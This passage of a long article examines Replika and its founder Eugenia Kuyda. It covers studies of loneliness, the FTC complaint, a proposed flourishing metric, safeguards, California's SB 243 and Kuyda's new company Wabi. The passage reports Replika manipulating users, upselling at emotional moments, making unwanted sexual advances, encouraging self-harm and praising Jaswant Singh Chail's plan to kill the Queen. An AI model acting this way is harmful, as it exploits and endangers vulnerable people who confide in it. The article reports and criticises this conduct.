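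This is the strongest evidence against Kuyda's claims, because it covers real Replika users over two years and all three comparisons had results in the same direction. It is still far from proof that Replika makes people lonelier. Matching can account for how lonely someone was last year, but not for a recent divorce, which is a common reason to try an AI companion. One of the 18 users interviewed had turned to a chatbot after losing a partner. People may also have used Replika for months before they first posted about it.

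The study's timing also complicates its results, because the researchers found their Replika users through posts from January 2023 onwards, and Luka removed erotic roleplay that February. Some people first posted on a Replika forum in those weeks because they were upset about the removal. Their distress would count in this study as an effect of using Replika, which in a way it was, but it is a different harm from growing lonelier while the app works as intended.

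The software also classified only about 90% of posts correctly in tests. If one post in a hundred is about suicide, a tool with that error rate will flag many posts that aren't. These errors should affect every group, so they don't explain the difference by themselves, but they could if Replika users began to write more about love and loss, which the software might misclassify as despair.

The interviews suggest that Replika can have opposite effects on different people. One man rehearsed a conversation with a friend on a chatbot with a similar personality, and said it helped. A young woman said she no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put human company first, but usually ended up in bed talking to her Replika. Kuyda's stories about the widower and the anxious student are probably true, and so is the young woman's, but none of them shows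 which outcome is more common.

Yuan and colleagues write that randomly assigning people to use an AI companion would be neither practical nor ethical, but the Harvard team had already done it for a week. A trial of Replika itself that lasted several months and measured both loneliness and time spent with friends would resolve much of the current dispute.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied what Replika said to people instead of how they felt afterwards. They collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that 10,149 users shared on Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. They judged that 10,371 of these (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Harassment and violence made up about a third of the harmful cases, and half of those were unwanted sexual advances or other sexual misconduct. Another quarter of the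 harmful cases were what the researchers call relational transgressions, such as ignoring users' feelings, controlling users or claiming to have cheated on them.

The 29.3% is the share of harmful excerpts among the screenshots users posted, not among all Replika conversations. People post screenshots of what is shocking or funny, and some users gave their Replika an imaginary gun to see what it would do. The misinformation category includes mistakes such as a Replika calling the French Open a golf tournament. The count may also be somewhat high. Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and found harm in 454, or 23%. They then had GPT-4o label the rest, and it found harm in about 30%.

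The excerpts do show that Replika did these things, some of them many times. In 304 cases it encouraged, acted out or made light of self-harm or suicide. One user said that they planned to die the next day, and the Replika told them to do their best and that it would all work out. These cases can't be meaningfully compared with the roughly 30 students who said Replika had saved them, because neither figure comes with a count of how many suicidal people talked to it. The same app could both save some users and encourage others to harm themselves, because a companion that never judges may be easier to confide in but may also agree with someone who ought to be contradicted. Zhang and colleagues also found Replika affirming users' bigotry and self-contempt. This is a weakness of the acceptance that Kuyda took from Carl Rogers, at least when software supplies it without any understanding.

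In 2024, Kuyda responded to criticism of this kind by telling the Washington Post that no one can anticipate everything people say in a chat, and that the technology had become much better. Her point about the technology is a fair reply to Zhang and colleagues, whose data end in March 2023 and include the crude models of Replika's early years, but a weaker reply to Yuan and colleagues, who followed many users well beyond that date. When Rödder mentioned studies that had found negative effects, Kuyda said, "Maybe they're partly right," but did not say which part of the criticism she accepted. She compared AI companions to smartphones, which she thinks are probably bad for people in many ways but also good for them.

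### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

Luka has made some of the same claims as Kuyda in its advertising. On 28 January 2025 the advocacy groups Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate the company. The Tech Justice Law Project summarises the complaint in *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). The groups allege that Luka's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical test had confirmed, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from people who did not exist. They also allege that Luka designed Replika to make users emotionally dependent and aimed some of the advertisements at teenagers.

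In *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, Chow (2025) gives examples of the sales methods the groups object to. A Replika would send a blurred "romantic" picture, and a user who tapped on it would see an offer to subscribe. Others allegedly suggested an upgrade at emotionally or sexually charged moments in a conversation. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance calls it "love-bombing" when Replikas declare affection early on.

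These are allegations from campaigners, one of which was already suing the rival company Character.AI. Some of the allegations are consistent with other research. Zhang and colleagues counted 365 excerpts in which Replika manipulated its user, and in one, it asked for a necklace that the user could not afford in the app's virtual currency. The charge that Luka misstated research is plausible given how Kuyda has described the Harvard experiments, though a loose summary in a talk is less serious than a false advertisement. Dependence is the hardest charge to prove. In the Stanford survey, one student complained of depending on Replika for their mental health, but the researchers saw no clear pattern of harm.

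Replika did not respond to Chow's repeated requests for comment. In August 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) still described the matter as a 67-page complaint, which suggests that the FTC had taken no public action on it. Chow had thought the complaint's prospects uncertain because the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had mostly argued for less regulation. In September 2024, Ferguson wrote that regulators should avoid dividing emotional responses into permitted and prohibited ones. That view would count against the part of the complaint about emotional dependence, but the FTC could pursue fake testimonials without taking a position on how people should feel about a chatbot.

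## Safety proposals, views on regulation and the move to Wabi, 2024–2026

On 17 January 2025, TED released a video of the talk in which Kuyda had praised Replika's effect on lonely people. In it, she also warned that AI companions could make people dependent, and she proposed a way to prevent this. Eleven days later, the campaigners filed their complaint, which accused Luka of making its users dependent.

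### The danger and the remedy

Kuyda thinks AI companions could harm people by working well, without ever turning against them. By Simpol's account of the talk, she expects an AI that knows its users and adapts to them in ways no person can, which will make those users less likely to spend time with each other. They could stay healthy and become "super productive" while they "slowly die inside". She compared the moment to the early days of social media, when people were too excited about its benefits to ask how it might harm them.

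Kuyda said it was too late to simply use less technology. She thinks the only solution is to build something even more powerful than phones and social media that brings people back together. This is the weakest step in her argument. Phones are hard to give up, but that doesn't show that a better companion is the only solution, and some schools are already trying another by banning phones. Kuyda also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since she sells companions.

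Kuyda's remedy starts with companies dropping engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, as a target. A company with two versions of a model usually tests both and keeps the one that scores higher on its target. If that target is engagement, a version that makes it harder to say goodbye will tend to win, even if nobody intended that. Kuyda said that relationships that keep people addicted are almost always unhealthy, yet companion companies are praised for high engagement.

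She proposes a human flourishing metric instead, which would cover meaning and purpose, close relationships, mental and physical health, and satisfaction with life. She told Pioneers of AI in November 2024 that Replika used to focus mostly on happiness, and that this was too narrow. Someone whose friend has just died is unhappy but may still be flourishing.

A companion with this goal would push its user towards other people. It might point out that they haven't spoken to a friend for two months, help them settle an argument with a partner, or suggest a walk after five hours on Twitter. Kuyda does not want it to maximise socialising, though. Sometimes it should tell the user to drop a friend who keeps pushing them down. This advice is sensible from someone who knows both people, but a companion hears only the user's side, and the user would lose a friend if it were wrong.

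### Measuring flourishing

Researchers already have a questionnaire for this, the Harvard Flourishing Index. It has 12 questions, each answered on a scale of 0 to 10, with two on each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) used the index in a survey of 1,025 Americans, so it is practical to run with a large group. In that survey, 67% said AI had a positive influence on their personal lives and about 4% said a negative one, but the question was about AI in general.

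Replika could give new users the questionnaire when they join and again after three, six and twelve months. To find out whether the app caused any change, the company would also need a comparison group, such as people who agreed to wait before starting. It would have to follow up with users who quit, since the app may have helped them least.

The relationship questions ask how content people are with their friendships and relationships, so a user who counts a Replika as a close friend could give a high score while seeing nobody. The metric would then rise in the situation that Kuyda fears. Averaging the six areas could also hide a decline in relationships. If a user's happiness rises from 4 to 7 and their score for relationships falls from 5 to 4, the average still goes up by a third of a point. Luka would need to track time with other people separately, and decide in advance how large a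 drop in that time is acceptable if the user is happier.

Flourishing also changes slowly, so an engineer choosing between two models this week can't wait a year to measure it and will need a quicker substitute. Luka used one in 2020, when it asked users whether they felt better after a chat, but Kuyda pointed out at the time that vodka would pass that test.

Replika does not appear to have published results from any flourishing metric. In *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, chief executive Klochko (2026) calls helping users flourish the "single goal" of the company's largest update so far. He says research at Stanford and Harvard found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection. The Stanford survey gives this some support, but the Harvard experiments used a different chatbot and measured loneliness. The new Replika will nudge users to contact people they know,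 and will also send them a poem "just because". A poem may be kind, but it also gives users a reason to open the app, so the company would need to publish figures showing whether such messages help users flourish or mainly increase use of the app.

### Turkle's objection

Kuyda got her question about what technology does *to* people from Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades. Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that the question had stuck with her forever and called Turkle a brilliant mind. Turkle herself says people should not use AI as a friend at all.

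Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* reports a speech Turkle gave in December 2023, and lists Replika among the chatbots she has studied. Turkle argued that a chatbot offers only "pretend empathy", because it has no body, has never lost anyone and does not care whether the user turns away to make dinner or to attempt suicide. "It's all the same to them", she said. She argued that people learn empathy from others who have lived a human life, and that friendship with a chatbot gives them no practice at it. Users tell her they like a companion because it removes the stress and second-guessing of relationships. Turkle thinks both are part of being human, and that people who get used to relationships without them will tolerate less from each other.

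Kuyda and Turkle disagree about what a well-designed companion could fix. Kuyda worries that people will spend too little time together, which reminders to ring a friend could help with. Turkle worries about how people will relate to each other when they do meet, because someone who has spent a year with a companion that never gets bored may find a friend hard work, even if the app often suggests calling them.

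Kuyda's partial answer is that a companion should sometimes challenge its user. This would be hard to sustain in a paid product, especially one that lets users return to an earlier version they liked better. But Turkle's claim that companions weaken empathy is a prediction, and the evidence on Replika so far doesn't settle it. Yuan and colleagues found that users wrote more about other people after joining Replika's forums. One wouldn't expect this from Turkle's argument, but writing about people is a poor measure of empathy.

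Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which studies the idea Kuyda borrowed for her metric, takes a view closer to Turkle's. It warns that people can't outsource their relationships, meaning and joy "and expect to flourish".

### Replika's safeguards

Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that Replika is only for adults. She said that children and teenagers meet plenty of people at school and that nobody yet knows how companions affect them, so companies should not experiment on them. In the TED talk she added that the industry should first show it can do a good job with adults. Her position was stricter than that of many competitors at the time, but Replika enforced it only with the age gate that the Italian regulator found easy to bypass. When Rödder pointed out in October 2025 that she only had to state her age, Kuyda asked what the alternative would be.

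As a second safeguard, Kuyda said, Luka looks for signs that a user may be suicidal, self-harming or homicidal, and refers them to experts such as a suicide hotline. 404 Media also reports that Replika sends a hotline link to users who seem suicidal. The excerpts that Zhang and colleagues collected show that this doesn't always work. Kuyda said Luka refers these users elsewhere because Replika is "not a mental health app" and does not advertise itself as one. A year later she told Rödder that users could think of it as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one". People who take that description seriously are more likely to bring a crisis to the app.

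The check for homicidal users either did not exist in December 2021 or failed. That month Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika he called Sarai. Prosecutors later told a London court that the chatbot said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin, and called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise". On Christmas Day he got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. Chail was psychotic and had already applied for military and police jobs to get near the royal family, so the chatbot probably did not give him the idea. But it encouraged him when a human friend might have called the police.

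Rödder asked how Kuyda could rule out something like the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two young people whose families blame their suicides on chatbots made by OpenAI and Character.AI. Kuyda knocked on the table three times and said that Luka could not guarantee it, but that "nothing like that has happened with us so far". Rödder had not asked about Chail, and as an answer about suicide, Kuyda's statement is compatible with the Windsor case. It can only mean that Luka knows of no such death, since a company may never learn why someone stopped replying. In both kinds of case, the fear is that a chatbot will go along with a person in crisis, and Replika had already done that with Chail.

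Luka's third protection is its business model. Kuyda wants users to pay so that they are not "the product", and hopes one day to replace subscriptions with donations based on how much users decide the companion has helped them. She also suggested that when someone downloads a companion app, it should state its main goal and how it makes money. Subscriptions remove one serious danger, that advertisers will pay to have a trusted companion recommend things, but the company still has an incentive to keep subscribers and sell upgrades.

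El Kaliouby raised that second problem, asking what would stop a companion from waiting for the right moment and then offering a feature for $3. Kuyda said she was "very worried about it". Eleven weeks later, the complaint to the FTC alleged that Replika was doing this.

### Industry standards or law

Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that she wouldn't know where to start with regulating companions, because the technology changes too fast for even people in the field to follow. She thought most founders meant well and needed to think harder about the risks. She was firmer by October 2025, when Rödder asked her about the law California was preparing. "I don't like it," she said, adding that the industry should develop its own standards with researchers. In her view, regulation can mainly ban things, and anyone who wanted to ban companions would have to start with porn and video games.

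Rödder objected that Kuyda seemed to be leaving a lot to users. People learn to handle knives as children, she said, but nobody teaches them to handle an AI companion. Kuyda replied that the responsibility lies with the founders, and that filters for suicide, self-harm and hate speech "have to exist". She did not say what should happen to a founder who leaves them out. Rödder said there were more than 300 active companion apps. A voluntary standard binds only the companies that adopt it, which is a bigger problem if, as Kuyda argued in her TED talk, engagement is what wins praise and investment. A company that gives it up will then lose ground to one that doesn't, and a law that applied to both would protect the more careful one.

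They also argued about identity checks. Kuyda said that Replika does nothing that would call for them, that most of its users are over 30, and that people don't want a company to store their ID next to their most private conversations. Rödder replied that Luka was planning to connect Replika to people's calendars and credit cards, which are also sensitive. Kuyda said that Luka doesn't store card details and that even Instagram doesn't ask for ID. Rödder pointed out that Instagram restricts pornography, whereas Replika restricts it only in the free version.

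The privacy argument is Kuyda's best, given what people tell a Replika. But an outside company can check a user's age and tell Luka only whether they are an adult, so Luka would not have to keep any documents. The age of most users does not matter, because an age check is for the few who are children. Kuyda also asked which website demands an ID and called the idea crazy, but by then Britain and many American states already required pornographic sites to verify that visitors were adults.

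California's law, Senate Bill 243, shows that regulation can do more than ban things. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, days after the interview, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, which must include referring them to a crisis service
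- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. From July 2027, companies must also report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. Researchers studying Replika have never had a figure like that, and it would help them judge claims about how many suicidal users the app reaches.

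Much of this matches what Kuyda says Replika already does. The law mostly adds that a company must publish its procedure and can be taken to court if it has none. It does not require proof of age, and its rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so they would probably do little to protect a teenager who lies to get past Replika's age gate.

### The handover and Wabi

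Kuyda stepped down as Replika's chief executive in early 2025 to found Wabi. Dmytro Klochko took over, and she stayed on as an adviser. She told Platformer that she left partly because she wanted to work with 10 to 15 people again instead of more than 100. She also thinks AI has made junior employees too expensive for a startup to hire, and she called the fear of losing jobs to AI "super justified".

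Wabi began as a way to create mini-apps, small programs that a user makes by describing them in plain language. Other users can adopt an app and change it. Kuyda made herself a weightlifting tracker, then asked it mid-workout to suggest the next exercise. Her team has a mini-app for voting on the office lunch. Hardly anything worked at first. In Wabi's own tests, quality was 10 to 15% when the company started and a little over 80% by the time of the interview. Newton made an app for judging podcast questions and found that the keyboard covered the button. Wabi said it would fix this, but did not fully do so.

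Kuyda said in an interview that both companies try to make people's lives better. She said Replika was meant to help people flourish, while Wabi gives them some control over software that otherwise comes from people who "don't love us" and want them to keep scrolling. She made a similar complaint about engagement in her TED talk. Yet she also argued in the interview that fitness and meditation apps provide little value because people soon stop using them, which judges an app by engagement. Someone who has learned to meditate may no longer need the app, just as the divorced man in her Replika story no longer needed his Replika.

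The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a first round of $20 million in November 2025. *Investing in Wabi*, by its partners Acharya and Moore (2025), compared the company to YouTube because it would let amateurs make and share software as YouTube had let them share video. By October 2026 the product had changed. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* (2026) reports that Kuyda opened a shared assistant to the public on 19 October. Friends can start a group chat about a trip, for example, and the assistant will help plan it and make a calendar or tracker inside the conversation. Kuyda had tried something similar in 2014 with IO, a chat service for travel and lifestyle requests.

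The change seems inconsistent with her earlier comment to Platformer that chat "cannot be the primary" way of using AI because people like to tap and scroll. But it fits her TED talk better than Replika does, because a group assistant is of little use without other people, while a companion has to send its user away to find them.

Wabi can also learn a great deal about its users, who can connect their email and calendars and link a bank account for financial tasks. Its privacy notice allows it to pass requests and data from these accounts to AI providers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, under agreements that forbid the providers to train models on this information. Kuyda argues that everything should stay on one platform because nobody would use a therapy app if the amateur who made it could read the logs. That is a good reason to keep the logs from the amateur, but it requires users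 to trust Wabi with all their data.

Wabi has not decided how it will make money. The service is free for now, and a profile by Preqin, a financial data company, says it has no "intrusive advertising", which does not rule out other advertising. Replika's subscription model may not suit Wabi, because Kuyda expects most subscription apps to disappear.

On 29 October, ten days after the assistant opened to the public, Wabi (2026) announced that it had raised $55 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and credited "strong early demand". The venture capital firm IVP led the round, and Bipsiq's *Wabi Raises $55 Million in Series A Led by IVP* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz and Amazon's Alexa Fund among the other investors. Kuyda was already negotiating the funding when the assistant opened, so the investors can have seen very little of how the public used it.
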